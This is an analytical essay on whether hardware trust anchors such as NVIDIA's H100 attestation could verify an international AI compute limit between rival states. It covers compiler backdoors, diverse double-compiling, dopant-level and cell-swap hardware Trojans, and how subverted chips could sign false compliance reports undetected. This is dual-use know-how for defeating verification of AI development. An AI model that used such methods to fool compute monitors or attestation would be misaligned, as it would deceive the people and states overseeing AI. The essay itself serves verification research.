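# Whether a trust anchor made by one state's firms can satisfy its rivals

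## The argument, step by step

A trust anchor, also called a root of trust, is the part of a computer chip, together with a secret key, that everyone relying on the chip trusts without proof. Every later claim about the machine, such as which program it is running or how much work it has done, depends on that component behaving as its makers describe. Companies already use trust anchors to check computers they do not own. Whether one government could use them to check another is less clear, because the firms that make the anchors are subject to governments.

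Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train an AI model. Neither wants foreign inspectors reading its models and code, so they agree to rely on reports from the chips. Each large data centre holds processors that NVIDIA, an American firm, designed and loaded with cryptographic keys, and that TSMC, a Taiwanese firm, made. Each processor keeps a signed count of the training it has done, and each government collects the other's counts. An official in Beijing receives a report that the largest training run at a Texas data centre used half the limit, and she must decide whether to believe it.

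No such agreement exists, but the case stays close to what researchers propose. The limit is the level above which Executive Order 14110, now revoked, required US developers to report a training run, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that would let a state show a rival how much computation went into a model, or that no model trained on a given set of chips had passed some threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements and finds on-chip verification in four of them. The choice of firms is also realistic. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and NVIDIA is the dominant chip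 designer, according to O'Gara and colleagues.

In this field, the party whose computers are checked is called the prover, and the party that checks them is called the verifier. In the example, each government is both.

### How attestation runs

The chip's report depends on attestation, a procedure in which a chip signs a statement about its identity and the software it is running. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the procedure for NVIDIA's H100, an AI processor, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. NVIDIA has published little of the design, so they had to work partly by intercepting the traffic between the firm's software and the chip.

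Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The secret key makes a signature, and the public key, which anyone may hold, checks it. The process begins during manufacture, when a unique secret key, called the device identity key, is written into fuses on the chip. Only one security processor inside the chip can read it. NVIDIA also signs a certificate that ties the matching public key to a genuine NVIDIA device.

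Each time the chip starts, it first runs code that nobody can change after manufacture. It loads its firmware (the low-level software that operates it), checks the firmware's signature, and then measures the firmware by computing hashes, short numbers that come out quite different if even one bit of the input changes. The chip combines these hashes with its fused secret to derive another key pair, the attestation key, and signs a certificate for it with the device identity key.

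A verifier requests proof by sending a random number that it will use only once, so that nobody can answer with an old report. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), the chip includes that number in its report and signs the whole report with the attestation key. On the H100, the report holds 64 records, each with the hash of a piece of firmware or configuration. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate, using its own copy of the root. It checks with an online NVIDIA service whether the firm has withdrawn any certificate in the chain. It then downloads the reference values that an untouched chip should produce from another NVIDIA service and compares them with the report. A single mismatch means that the chip is not in its expected state.

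None of the steps so far counts training operations. Attestation ties a report to a known program on a known chip, but the program has to do the counting. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sketches a design in which the chip would run only approved system software, that software would log the chip's work, and the chip would sign certificates recording which code and data produced which model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty hardware mechanisms for readiness and placed on-chip metering among those that still need research. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development by the leading chip firms, and four more years for wide deployment. A finished meter would still sign its counts with a key that someone had installed.

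Commercial attestation also addresses a different worry from Beijing's. The typical customer rents a processor in someone else's data centre and fears the data centre's operator. NVIDIA's threat model, as Gu and colleagues describe it, therefore treats the host machine and its administrators as hostile, and the customer relies on NVIDIA's own signatures. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls such mechanisms strong but lists trust in the vendor's key hierarchy among their requirements. That is a modest requirement for a bank or a hospital. Baker and colleagues point out that verification between states is unusual because the designer, the manufacturer, the cloud provider and the user may all be colluding against the verifier at their government's direction.

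### Designing, fabricating and keying

An anchor is the product of three kinds of work, and a dishonest party at any of them could corrupt it.

The component's designer decides which circuits guard the key, what the permanent start-up code checks, and what each part of the chip can read. A weakness in the design goes into every unit, because a factory that follows the design reproduces it. Security researchers call a deliberate weakness a backdoor. Outsiders currently know little about the design stage on AI chips. Gu and colleagues found that a talk on the H100 and NVIDIA's patents differed on which internal processor handles attestation, and they could not settle the exact details from outside.

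The fabricator turns the design into silicon, and could add or alter circuits without telling the designer. Much research on hardware security therefore assumes an honest designer and a suspect factory, and its remedy is to check that the chip matches the design. Baker and colleagues note that this check is not enough if the designer is also suspect. A perfect match shows only that the factory followed the design, and somebody still has to show that the design contains no backdoor.

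Keying means putting the secret into each chip and signing the certificate that goes with it. It need not touch the circuits, but anyone who kept a copy of a chip's secret, or who could misuse the vendor's signing key, could produce flawless reports from a machine other than that chip. Keying can involve several authorities. For the trays that hold NVIDIA's network switches, NVIDIA (2026) lists a root authority, an intermediate authority at headquarters, and provisioning authorities for each manufacturing facility. Keying can also be partly divided between vendor and customer. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains that the BlueField-3, a networking processor, has spare slots in which customers can install their own certificate chains, though NVIDIA still designed the circuits.

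A chip's designer keeps a role in attestation after the sale. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, published a general model of attestation by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. It gives separate names to the parties that endorse a device, supply reference values and appraise the evidence. With an H100, NVIDIA endorses the device and supplies the reference values, and it will also appraise the evidence if asked. Intel, whose own attestation service works alongside NVIDIA's, describes an NVIDIA service that compares a chip's evidence with "golden measurements" that NVIDIA also stores. NVIDIA signs the firmware updates as well. Baker and colleagues think a verifier could take some of these jobs away from the vendor. A party the verifier chooses might approve firmware, and the prover and verifier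 might work out the reference values together. But no one else can take over the design and fabrication of a chip that already exists.

A maker's state is any state with legal power over a firm that designs, fabricates or keys the anchor. The chips in the example have two such states, the United States and Taiwan, and possibly others, depending on where the anchor is keyed.

### What a rival fears

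Subversion is any deliberate, hidden change to the anchor, or misuse of its keys, that serves the maker's state. It may affect every unit of a product (class-wide) or only selected units, such as those bound for one customer (targeted). It could cause three harms.

The maker's state could exploit the chips in three ways. It could use a hidden weakness to read the models, data or code on its rival's chips. It could disable or slow those chips whenever it chose. Finally, the chips in the maker's own data centres could sign false statements of compliance while its developers break the agreement.

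Some proposals would build in the power to shut chips off, so shutting them off would not always require a hidden change. O'Gara and colleagues discuss chips that operate only while they hold a valid licence, and deactivating chips that turn up in countries under export control. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, worry that one bloc could hide a deliberate flaw in the licensing mechanism and later use it to restrict the other bloc's chips in unexpected ways. Which of the harms matters most to a government depends on whether it runs the chips or reads their reports.

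### The four premises

In the writings on AI verification the argument mostly appears as a design requirement or a listed risk. Set out in full, it runs like this:

1. The anchor is uncheckable: a rival cannot establish by examination that it is honest.
2. Its makers are compellable: the maker's state can make or induce them to subvert it in secret.
3. The maker's state is motivated: in a rivalry, it has reason to do so.
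4. The risk is unacceptable: a state should not rest high stakes on something its rival may have subverted undetected.

Therefore no anchor that one state's firms design, fabricate or key can satisfy that state's rivals.

Premise 1 nearly follows from the definition of a root of trust in computer security. The international standard ISO/IEC 11889, as quoted in AKIT's *root of trust*, an Estonian glossary entry, defines it as a component that has to behave as expected "because its misbehavior cannot be detected". But this refers to detection from within the system, where nothing sits beneath the bottom layer to measure it. A laboratory that can cut a chip open and image its circuits is not limited in that way, and what it can find is a question for evidence.

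Gu and colleagues show that today's leading design is closed, which supports premise 1 for the H100, but the conclusion covers every anchor a single state's firms could make, including ones built for scrutiny. Petrie and colleagues want an anchor of that kind, with a design fully open to audit, a tamper-resistant casing and a supply chain monitored to every party's satisfaction. Aarne and Petrie concede that someone could slip a subtle flaw into even an open design. They expect that an international review, with a justification for every design choice, would probably settle the matter, though "sufficiently suspicious states" might still insist on jointly designing a new component from scratch. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more pessimistic, listing NVIDIA, TSMC, Micron and Intel among the many firms that would all have to be free of suspicion.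 It finds it unclear what would produce mutual confidence, perhaps years of collaboration. So people who want hardware verification to work largely accept premise 1 for off-the-shelf chips, but disagree about whether anyone can build an anchor to which it doesn't apply.

Premise 2 requires both power and secrecy. The power may be compelled assistance, where a state uses the law to make a firm help it, often under an order not to talk. It may also be softer, such as a contract, a favour or an appeal to patriotism. A state with one well-placed engineer might not need the firm's management, which is presumably why Aarne and Petrie would check the staff of production facilities for ties to intelligence agencies. A government that can give a firm any order but cannot keep the order secret does not satisfy premise 2.

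The reason to cheat in premise 3 follows from the reason states want verification. Baker and colleagues observe that states may refuse to restrain their AI development without proof that others are doing the same, since one-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. A state that evades the limit behind false reports leaves its rival restrained alone, which gives it a reason to cheat. The premise does not claim that this reason outweighs the consequences of being caught.

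The argument depends most on premise 4, where the words "may have" can be read in two ways. On the strict reading, a state should never rely on an anchor if undetected subversion is possible. Together with premises 1 to 3, this directly implies the conclusion, but hardly any arrangement between rivals would meet that standard.

The looser reading asks how likely subversion is. Let *p* be the relying state's estimate of the probability that its rival has subverted the anchor and will get away with it. Let *G* be what the state gains from a limit that really holds, compared with having no agreement, and *L* what it loses if it keeps to the limit while the rival secretly does not. Relying on the anchor is then worthwhile when

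(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*, or equivalently *p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If the loss is nine times the gain, the state can accept a *p* of up to 10 per cent. If the loss is 99 times the gain, the limit is 1 per cent. Read this way, the argument needs an estimate of *p*, which its first three premises do not supply. They show only that the rival could cheat and might want to. A government could accept all three and still put *p* at one in five or one in five hundred, and whether the conclusion follows depends on that estimate.

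Ansari favours a standard short of certainty. He argues that hardware for AI governance should be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves a trace an inspector can find, and compares this with the assurance that the International Atomic Energy Agency provides for nuclear material. This approach works better against a chip's holder than against its maker, because drilling into a sealed casing breaks the seal, while a designer who weakens the circuit before it is sealed leaves no such trace.

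### Two meanings of "satisfy"

The conclusion that an anchor cannot satisfy a rival is also ambiguous. It may mean that the rival's government will refuse the anchor, or that the government would have no good reason to accept it. Birkholz and colleagues make nearly the same distinction for machines. They describe trust as a choice that one party makes about a system, and trustworthiness as a quality of the system that can inform that choice.

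A government might accept a foreign anchor that it has no grounds to trust, because it needs the chips and has no other supplier. It might also reject an anchor that its own engineers consider sound, because it wants to build up a domestic industry or because no minister cares to defend the purchase. Evidence that a government will accept an anchor is therefore weak evidence that the anchor deserves trust, and the reverse is also true. For example, a ban on a rival's equipment shows what a government would not accept, but it is little evidence that the equipment was untrustworthy.

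The evidence for the prediction is what states have bought from rivals, what they have banned, and what they have agreed to in treaties. The evidence for the judgement is what laboratories can find in a chip, what the law lets a state demand of its firms, how likely a secret is to come out, and how much a state stands to lose. Much of the technical literature bears only on the judgement. Koopmanschap and Barten, for instance, analyse only technical feasibility and leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions, which strongly affect whether a government signs.

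Nuclear arms control helps answer both questions, if the comparison is made with care. It shows what rivals accepted when each had to rely on equipment the other might have corrupted. Where those governments had able specialists, plenty of time and a great deal at stake, their acceptance is also some evidence that accepting was reasonable.

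## Why a chip cannot vouch for itself

Premise 1 is that a rival cannot verify that an anchor is honest by examining it. The best-known support for this comes from software. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984) explained how a programmer could put a backdoor in a program and leave no trace of it in the source code.

The attack works through a compiler, a program that translates the source code people write into the binary code a processor runs. People usually inspect the source, so they have to trust the compiler to produce binary that matches it.

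### A compiler that hides its own corruption

Thompson builds the attack in three stages. He begins with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. It matters later that such a program can easily be written by another program and can carry any amount of extra material, which it copies along with everything else.

He then shows that a compiler can contain information that appears nowhere in its source. The Unix compiler for the language C is itself a C program, so each version of the compiler translates the next. Suppose a programmer wants the compiler to accept "\v" as the name of the vertical tab character. The existing compiler rejects it, so the programmer first writes the character's number, 11, in the source, compiles it and installs the result. The new compiler accepts "\v", so the programmer can replace the 11 in the source with "\v". The source no longer contains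 the number 11, but each compiler still writes it into the next one.

In the last stage, Thompson altered the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, the result also accepted a password he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration that made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled its own source. This was the self-copying program from the first stage, with the login backdoor as its extra material. Thompson compiled the altered source once, installed the binary as the official compiler, and restored the clean source. After that, compiling the clean source still produced a corrupted compiler, which in turn produced a login program that let Thompson in.

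Thompson's original attack took only 99 lines of code and a 20-line script. In 2023 he sent it to someone who had asked for it, and *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023) reports the results of running it on a simulated 1970s Unix system. An uncorrupted compiler turned the clean source into a binary of 10,724 bytes, and the corrupted one turned the same source into a binary of 12,918 bytes.

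Accounts differ on whether the victims noticed. Thompson let another group at Bell Labs take a copy of the corrupted compiler, and he says that they broke it by accident without finding out what it was. In the 2023 account, which draws on many retellings, the group noticed something was wrong because the compiler grew each time it compiled itself. A bug in Thompson's code caused the growth. Nobody discovered the backdoor by reading the source in either version.

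Thompson concludes, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He adds that no amount of checking source code will protect a user from untrusted code. He says he could have attacked any program that handles other programs, or the microcode, the lowest-level instructions inside a processor. Such bugs get harder to find at each lower level, and he thinks a well-installed microcode bug would be "almost impossible to detect".

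Thompson's demonstration shows only that reading the source does not establish what a binary does if an untrusted tool translated it. It does not show that every other kind of examination must fail. The words "totally create" also set a standard that nobody meets, because they cover the compiler, the editor and the processor as well as the program.

### The same problem in a chip

Attestation has the same problem when permanent start-up code measures the chip's firmware. If an attacker replaces the firmware, start-up code that works correctly reports a hash that does not match the vendor's reference value, *h*.

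Suppose the designer has hidden a few extra instructions in the start-up code that load altered firmware but write *h* in the report. The signature and certificates are genuine, so the verifier cannot tell this report from an accurate one. Another component could measure the start-up code, but then the verifier would have to trust that component. Making the start-up code permanent prevents later tampering but does not remove instructions the designer has already hidden in it.

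A chip's circuits also come from a kind of compiler. Designers write in a hardware description language, and software tools turn that text into a layout, the pattern of shapes that the factory prints on silicon. A corrupted tool could add a backdoor to the chip, as Thompson's compiler did to the login program.

Even the designer may not know exactly what the factory prints. Wheeler's doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), gives several reasons. The standard library circuits shown in designers' tools may differ from the ones on the finished chip. Designers also buy blocks of circuitry from firms around the world, sometimes under contracts that forbid them to look inside. Factories adjust layouts to correct for quantum effects without disclosing the changes. An honest designer could therefore assure a foreign buyer that a chip contained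 no backdoor and still be wrong.

Wheeler nevertheless considered self-copying attacks much less likely in hardware than in software. A machine that helps make chips usually works at a far lower level than the chip's design, so it is hard to build one that corrupts the right product and leaves no faults in others. Attackers also have easier options, and a state that controls the design firm can have the firm's engineers put the weakness into each new generation by hand. Thompson's argument matters for chips mainly because it explains why a chip's own report cannot rule out these simpler attacks.

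### Compiling the compiler twice

Security specialists long assumed that Thompson's attack had no defence, according to *Countering "Trusting Trust"* (2006), a post on the blog Schneier on Security. The post discussed a paper that offered one, Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005). Wheeler's method, which uses a second compiler to check the first, developed an idea that Henry Spencer had posted online in a few sentences in 1998.

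Let *A* be the suspect compiler's binary and *s* its published source code. Let *T* be a different compiler that can translate *s*, and write c(*s*, *X*) for the binary that compiler *X* produces from *s*. The check has four steps:

1. Compile *s* with the suspect compiler and confirm that c(*s*, *A*) is identical to *A*.
2. Compile *s* with the other compiler to get *B*₁ = c(*s*, *T*).
3. Compile *s* again with that result to get *B*₂ = c(*s*, *B*₁).
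4. Compare *B*₂ with *A*, bit for bit.

We can test Thompson's compiler this way if we assume that the other programs involved in compiling are uncorrupted. The suspect binary *A* has 12,918 bytes. It passes step 1 because a corrupted compiler reproduces itself faithfully. In step 2, *T* might produce a binary *B*₁ of, say, 15,000 bytes that looks nothing like *A*, but because *T* has translated *s* correctly, *B*₁ still compiles C programs as *s* describes. In step 3, *B*₁ compiles *s* into a binary of 10,724 bytes. This is 2,194 bytes shorter than *A*, so *A* contains something that its source does not. If *A* were uncorrupted, the two files would be identical, because both would come from applying the same rules to the same text.

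*B*₁ and an honest *A* would behave alike but look different, and no general procedure can decide whether two different programs always behave alike. The second compilation replaces that problem with checking whether two files are identical, which is trivial.

The method rests on several assumptions. *T* has to interpret the programming language as *s* requires. The suspect compiler has to be deterministic, giving the same output for the same input, so the checker has to control things like embedded timestamps. The options and libraries that affect the output must also match. The checker also needs the true source, the binary that people actually run, and a machine that does not interfere with the test.

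Most importantly, *T* need not be free of malicious code. Wheeler calls a compiler "trusted" if there is justified confidence that it contains nothing that would affect this test. *T* could insert a backdoor only into banking software, and the result would be the same. If *T* corrupted *B*₁ in a way that changed *B*₂, the comparison would fail and the checker would investigate a false alarm. The check misses the attack only if *T* alters *s* in the same way *A* does.

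An attacker would therefore have to put matching alterations into every compiler the checker might choose, including one the checker wrote privately for the test. Wheeler points out that this reverses the usual situation in computer security, where the defender must protect everything and the attacker needs only one weakness. A checker can also repeat the test with several compilers.

The dissertation reports trials on four compilers, including GCC (a large C compiler used in industry) and a small compiler that another researcher had deliberately corrupted. Double compilation reproduced the honest version of the small compiler and exposed the corrupted one. The method was harder to apply to widely distributed software. Wheeler and his colleagues struggled to recreate the GCC binary in Fedora, a version of Linux, even with help from Red Hat, because distributors do not always record exactly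 how they built a program.

A match shows only that the binary corresponds to the source. The source may still contain a backdoor, perhaps disguised as an ordinary mistake, so someone has to read it. Wheeler compares a successful check to a legal proof rather than a mathematical one, because it depends on confidence that *T* does not share the corruption. In the terms of premise 4, a successful check lowers the relying state's estimate *p*, but not to zero.

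That still seriously qualifies premise 1. Chinese engineers could check an American compiler using a Chinese one as *T*, and gain good evidence that the American binary contains nothing absent from its source. They would not have to trust the American firm or persuade anyone in Washington to trust the Chinese compiler. But they would need the source code, so a rival's software is uncheckable mainly when the rival keeps its source secret.

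### Starting from 357 bytes

Another approach is to reduce the amount of binary code that users must accept without checking. Guix, a free-software project that distributes a Linux-based operating system, has taken this furthest. Like other such systems, it used to start from a set of ready-made binaries, including a compiler, and build everything else from source. These came to about 250 MB, and the Guix manual calls auditing them "next to impossible". Guix announced that an intermediate step had cut the set to about 60 MB.

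Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023) reports that more than 22,000 software packages can now be traced back to a 357-byte program called hex0. The program reads pairs of hexadecimal digits (a compact notation for binary numbers) and writes out the corresponding bytes. Each byte of hex0 corresponds to two characters in a commented text file, so a patient person can check the whole program by hand. Hex0 builds a slightly more capable tool, which builds another, and after many steps the chain reaches a simple C compiler, then an old version of GCC, then modern software.

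The project still has gaps. In 2023 the process needed a separate ready-made program of about 25 MB to run the build steps and worked only on x86 processors, and the developers had not yet solved the problem for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Linuxiac's *GNU Guix 1.5 Brings Plasma 6.5, GNOME 46, Rootless Mode, and More* reports that the later release further reduced the amount of ready-made code.

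Even a perfect version would run on a processor somebody else made. A user can read all 357 bytes and still not know whether the processor executes them as written.

### What a hardware version would need

Part of a trust anchor is software. Wheeler notes that microcode and a computer's start-up software begin as source code, so double compilation applies to them as to any program. If a vendor gave a rival the source of its chip's start-up code and firmware, the rival could check much of what the anchor runs.

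The circuits are harder to check. Wheeler sets out three requirements for extending the method to them. The checker needs an independent way to turn the design into a layout, perhaps with separate design tools and a simulated chip. The checker also needs the correct layout for comparison, which many firms keep secret even from their own customers. Finally, the checker needs a physical test of whether the chip matches the layout. Electron microscopes might gather enough information to show a match with acceptable probability, but real chips have small defects, so the test could report differences that do not matter. Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned chip layout to its design as an open research problem in AI verification. A pass would also apply only to the chip tested, whereas anyone can confirm in seconds that a million copies of a file are identical.

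A difference between similar chips from an American firm and a Chinese firm would not be evidence of subversion. Two makers use different circuit libraries, transistors and manufacturing steps, so even the same written design would become different patterns on silicon. Double compilation avoids this problem for compilers because a compiler can compile a compiler. The dissimilar binary *B*₁ produces another compiler, and the checker compares that one instead of *B*₁. A processor produces only data, so no second step yields a chip that should match the first.

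Processors from rival makers could run the same design software on the same input, and the resulting layout files should match bit for bit if the software is deterministic. A match would be evidence that neither processor had interfered with that calculation. It would not show what a factory later made from the file, or whether either chip's anchor was trustworthy. Running an AI workload on hardware from both sides is a related idea, but it is meant to check the workload's results, not the anchor.

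Comparing circuits cannot show whether the firm that installed a chip's key kept a copy. A rival might install its own keys instead, but it would still depend on the maker's circuits to keep them secret.

### Does the argument prove too much?

A government that rejected every anchor it could not check all the way down would also have to reject its own computers. American AI processors are made in Taiwan with lithography machines (the equipment that projects circuit patterns onto silicon) from the Dutch firm ASML, and they carry memory chips from South Korea. Chinese chip designers have relied heavily on American design software. No state makes an advanced processor entirely with its own tools, and one that did would still have to trust the engineers who built those tools. The Pentagon uses chips that it cannot trust by Thompson's standard.

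One reply is that suppliers differ in how much harm they can do. A design tool handles the whole circuit and could alter the part that guards the key. A memory chip could leak or corrupt the data it holds but does not contain the processor's identity key. A lithography machine prints whatever pattern it receives, and its maker would find it hard to build in a change that weakened one future chip without affecting the rest. So a state might reasonably accept foreign lithography machines but refuse a foreign anchor. This explains why the anchor deserves more attention than the machines, but not why a rival's anchor is worse than a domestic one.

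Another reply is that a government can learn things about its own firms that it cannot learn by examining a chip. It can send staff into the factory, question the designers, inspect the records of who handled the keys, and prosecute anyone who lied. A rival usually has only the finished product and whatever documents the maker chooses to share. But the two sides could negotiate access. If the maker's state let foreign inspectors watch an anchor's design, fabrication and keying, much of the home government's advantage would disappear, although the inspectors would still face the gaps that Wheeler describes.

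The more important difference is who can give the makers orders and who would benefit. The subtitle of Thompson's lecture suggests that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more than trusting a claim that the software is clean. When the software comes from a rival state, those people live under that state's laws. Washington has little reason to make an American firm put false reports into machines that Washington itself relies on, but Beijing has to consider that Washington might order false reports to deceive China. These are premises 2 and 3, and without them the regress gives China no more reason to reject an American anchor than a Chinese one.

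The same point applies to suppliers earlier in the supply chain. If American law could compel a design-software firm to corrupt its tools, a Chinese anchor designed with those tools would carry some of the risk that China wanted to avoid by making its own. Buying at home would then not always be safer than buying from a third country with no stake in the rivalry.

The objection also counts against the strict reading of premise 4. A state that followed it would have to examine the origin of every tool used to make every chip it owned, and would probably have to stop using most of those chips. Governments routinely accept a small risk of this kind. They need to know how much larger *p* is for a rival's anchor than for a domestic one, which cannot be worked out from the regress.

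## What inspection of a foreign chip can find

Manufacturers routinely take chips apart to find out why a part failed, and firms in patent disputes do it to learn whether a competitor has copied a circuit. Baker and colleagues suggest that a government could use the same methods to check a rival's hardware. Technicians remove the chip's layers one at a time and photograph each with a scanning electron microscope, which shows much finer detail than a light microscope. Analysts then reconstruct the circuit from the pictures.

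This destroys the chip. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues mention gentler methods in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), but X-ray imaging at the necessary resolution has so far needed a particle accelerator, and infrared imaging shows less detail. Because a chip that a laboratory has examined can't go on to sign reports, a government has to examine a sample and draw conclusions about the rest. How many chips it has to examine depends on how many its rival is likely to have altered.

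Testing how the chip behaves is cheaper than physically inspecting it, but it can easily miss a hidden function triggered by one particular input. If that input is a 128-bit number, there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities, and a million machines each testing a billion per second would take about 10^16 years to try them all. Dorschel and colleagues recommend routine functional and electrical tests only as a supplement to physical inspection.

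### Alterations in the factory

A hardware Trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to a chip's circuits. A crude one adds circuitry, which a microscope can show. In 2013 Georg Becker and three co-authors demonstrated one that adds no circuitry. They changed the dopants, small amounts of other elements that control how silicon conducts, in the design's existing transistors. According to their paper, as quoted in Threatpost's *Researchers Develop Undetectable Hardware Trojans*, every wiring layer still looked legitimate. The change therefore resisted detailed optical inspection and comparison with a "golden chip", one the inspector already knows is free of tampering.

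The team tried the technique on the design of the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Computers make secret keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys.

Thirteen months later, Sugawara and colleagues presented *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014), which Dorschel and colleagues cite as an example of electron microscopy that makes differences in doping visible. A better method could therefore reveal an alteration that had defeated the usual methods in 2013. Dorschel and colleagues also warn that imaging a whole chip this way at uniform quality would be costly and difficult. An anchor occupies only a small part of a chip, so imaging the anchor alone should be more practical, provided the inspector knows where it is.

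In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2014), the extended version of the 2013 paper, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues noted that nobody had yet reported a hardware Trojan in practice. Either states seldom used them or nobody had looked closely enough, and the team's result made the second explanation harder to dismiss.

### Four generations of chips

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner and colleagues (2023) tested how well inspection works on real chips. Dorschel and colleagues, three of whom also worked on that study, describe the experiment and reanalyse its data.

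The 2023 team photographed four chips, made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre processes, from the back. These numbers refer to manufacturing generations, and a smaller number means a denser chip. The team also had a layout file for each chip. Designers assemble most of a digital chip from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each do a simple job such as reversing a signal. A factory's library usually offers a few hundred types. In a few places on each chip, the cell in the silicon differed in type from the one in the layout file. Software compared the image of each cell with the first example it had found of the type named in the file, and people checked the poor matches.

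Dorschel and colleagues later ran a new method on the same images. The results for swapped cells were:

| Process | Swapped cells | Found by the 2023 method | False alarms, 2023 method | Found by Dorschel and colleagues | False alarms, 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 6 | 136 | 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | more than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 6 | 3 | 343 | 6 | 91 |

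The 2023 method found 21 of the 24 swaps, and all three misses were on the densest chip. A person has to check each falsely flagged cell by eye, so a few hundred false alarms are tolerable. The new method did badly on the 65 nm chip because it misclassified bright blemishes in the images as parts of the circuit.

The 2023 team could not tell whether the 28 nm chip was harder because the images were blurred, which a better microscope would fix, or because the cells themselves looked alike, in which case a sharper picture would not help much. Dorschel and colleagues separated the two causes by reducing each cell to the positions of its vias, vertical connections that show up as bright dots. They compared 50 copies of each cell type, or fewer where the chip had fewer, and kept only the dots that appeared in most copies, which removed most of the noise. They then scored the similarity of each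 pair of cell types as the share of distinct dot positions that match, so two cells with 12 matches among 16 positions score 0.75.

Cells with different functions scored about 0.35 to 0.37 on average in the three older libraries, and 0.5 in the 28 nm library. The 28 nm library had five pairs with identical patterns, and the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries had one each. Nearly all the look-alikes had opposite functions, such as a cell that passes a signal on and one that reverses it. The problem therefore lay largely in the cells. However, the team limits its finding to this kind of image and acknowledges that dopant-sensitive microscopy might tell some of the pairs apart.

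This makes the new method's perfect score less reassuring. A capable attacker would choose swaps for their resemblance, which the 2023 team did not do. Dorschel and colleagues showed what such an attacker could achieve by preparing altered layouts of a small open-source processor, without manufacturing them. A handful of look-alike swaps disabled the check that keeps ordinary programs out of protected memory, where a computer may hold its keys. Images like those from 2023 would not have revealed the change.

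They also found that a designer can make a factory's tampering much easier to see by avoiding the cells that have look-alikes. In the 28 nm library this meant giving up nine types of cell, which made the processor 0.013 per cent larger and raised its power use by 0.022 per cent. A factory could still insert one of the forbidden cells, but it would no longer resemble anything in the honest design. How easily a chip can be checked therefore depends partly on whether its designer chose to avoid those cells.

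Dorschel and colleagues considered only attackers who swap cells from one library, such as an intruder or a single employee with access to the files. They say that no practical defence exists against a factory that can alter its product without restriction. A state that controls a factory may have nearly that much freedom, although larger changes usually involve more people and visible departures from normal procedure.

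### From 28 nanometres to a leading AI chip

The public images stop at 28 nm, and leading AI processors come from processes several generations denser. Dorschel and colleagues predict that look-alikes will become more common as chips shrink. They extrapolate from four libraries, only one of them at 28 nm, and libraries vary. The 65 nm library contained no identical pairs, and another group they cite found none at 55 nm.

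The size of modern chips makes inspection harder. Ansari says the H100 has 80 billion transistors, and Baker and colleagues note that a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues think a verifier could still work quickly by using a separate copy of the chip to expose each layer, examining several samples at once, and using machines with many electron beams. Equipment that writes the master patterns for chip factories already uses 260,000 beams. This would be expensive and would destroy many chips.

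The verifier could save much of this effort by scanning only the anchor, which is easier if the anchor is a dedicated security module with a clear boundary. According to Baker and colleagues, leading AI chips lack such a module, and NVIDIA's processors instead use a built-in processor that also performs other functions. Gu and colleagues could not determine exactly which internal processor handles attestation on the H100, so a foreign laboratory might not know which part to photograph.

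Chinese engineers inspecting an H100 would also lack the layout file that the 2023 team had. NVIDIA does not publish its layouts, so the engineers could compare an H100 only with other H100s. A difference between chips might expose targeted subversion, such as an alteration made only to units bound for China. The comparison would not reveal an alteration made to every H100, because the chips would all match.

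A government could watch the factory instead. Aarne and Petrie suggest locking the manufacturing equipment so it produces only the agreed design, and requiring an international representative's approval for any change. Representatives of each bloc would be on site, and someone other than the manufacturer would test the finished chips. These measures could deter or catch alterations that a microscope would miss, but they need the consent of the factory and its government.

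### Flaws in the plans

Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for producing random numbers that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2006, is the best-known example of a weakness that a chip would inherit from its design. Its two constants, *P* and *Q*, are points on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure that supports a kind of arithmetic. Some whole number *d* always satisfies *P* = *d* × *Q*. Nobody can feasibly calculate *d* from *P* and *Q* alone, but a person who chose *d* first and derived the constants from it would know it. That person could calculate the generator's internal state from a short stretch of its output and predict what it would produce next.

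Anyone could read the standard, and cryptographers publicly raised this possibility in 2007, but they could not establish whether anybody knew *d*. A laboratory examining a chip built to the standard could confirm that the circuit matched the design, that the design matched the standard, and that the constants were the published ones. It would get the same results whether or not a backdoor existed, because the backdoor would be a number written down somewhere else. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency planted the weakness, and only documents and witnesses can settle whether it did.

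Outsiders distrusted some of the tables in DES, an older American encryption standard, because the designers had not explained them. Cryptographers later found that the tables protected the cipher against a form of attack that was not publicly known when the standard appeared. An unexplained choice may have a good reason or a bad one, and an inspector who sees only the finished design may be unable to tell which.

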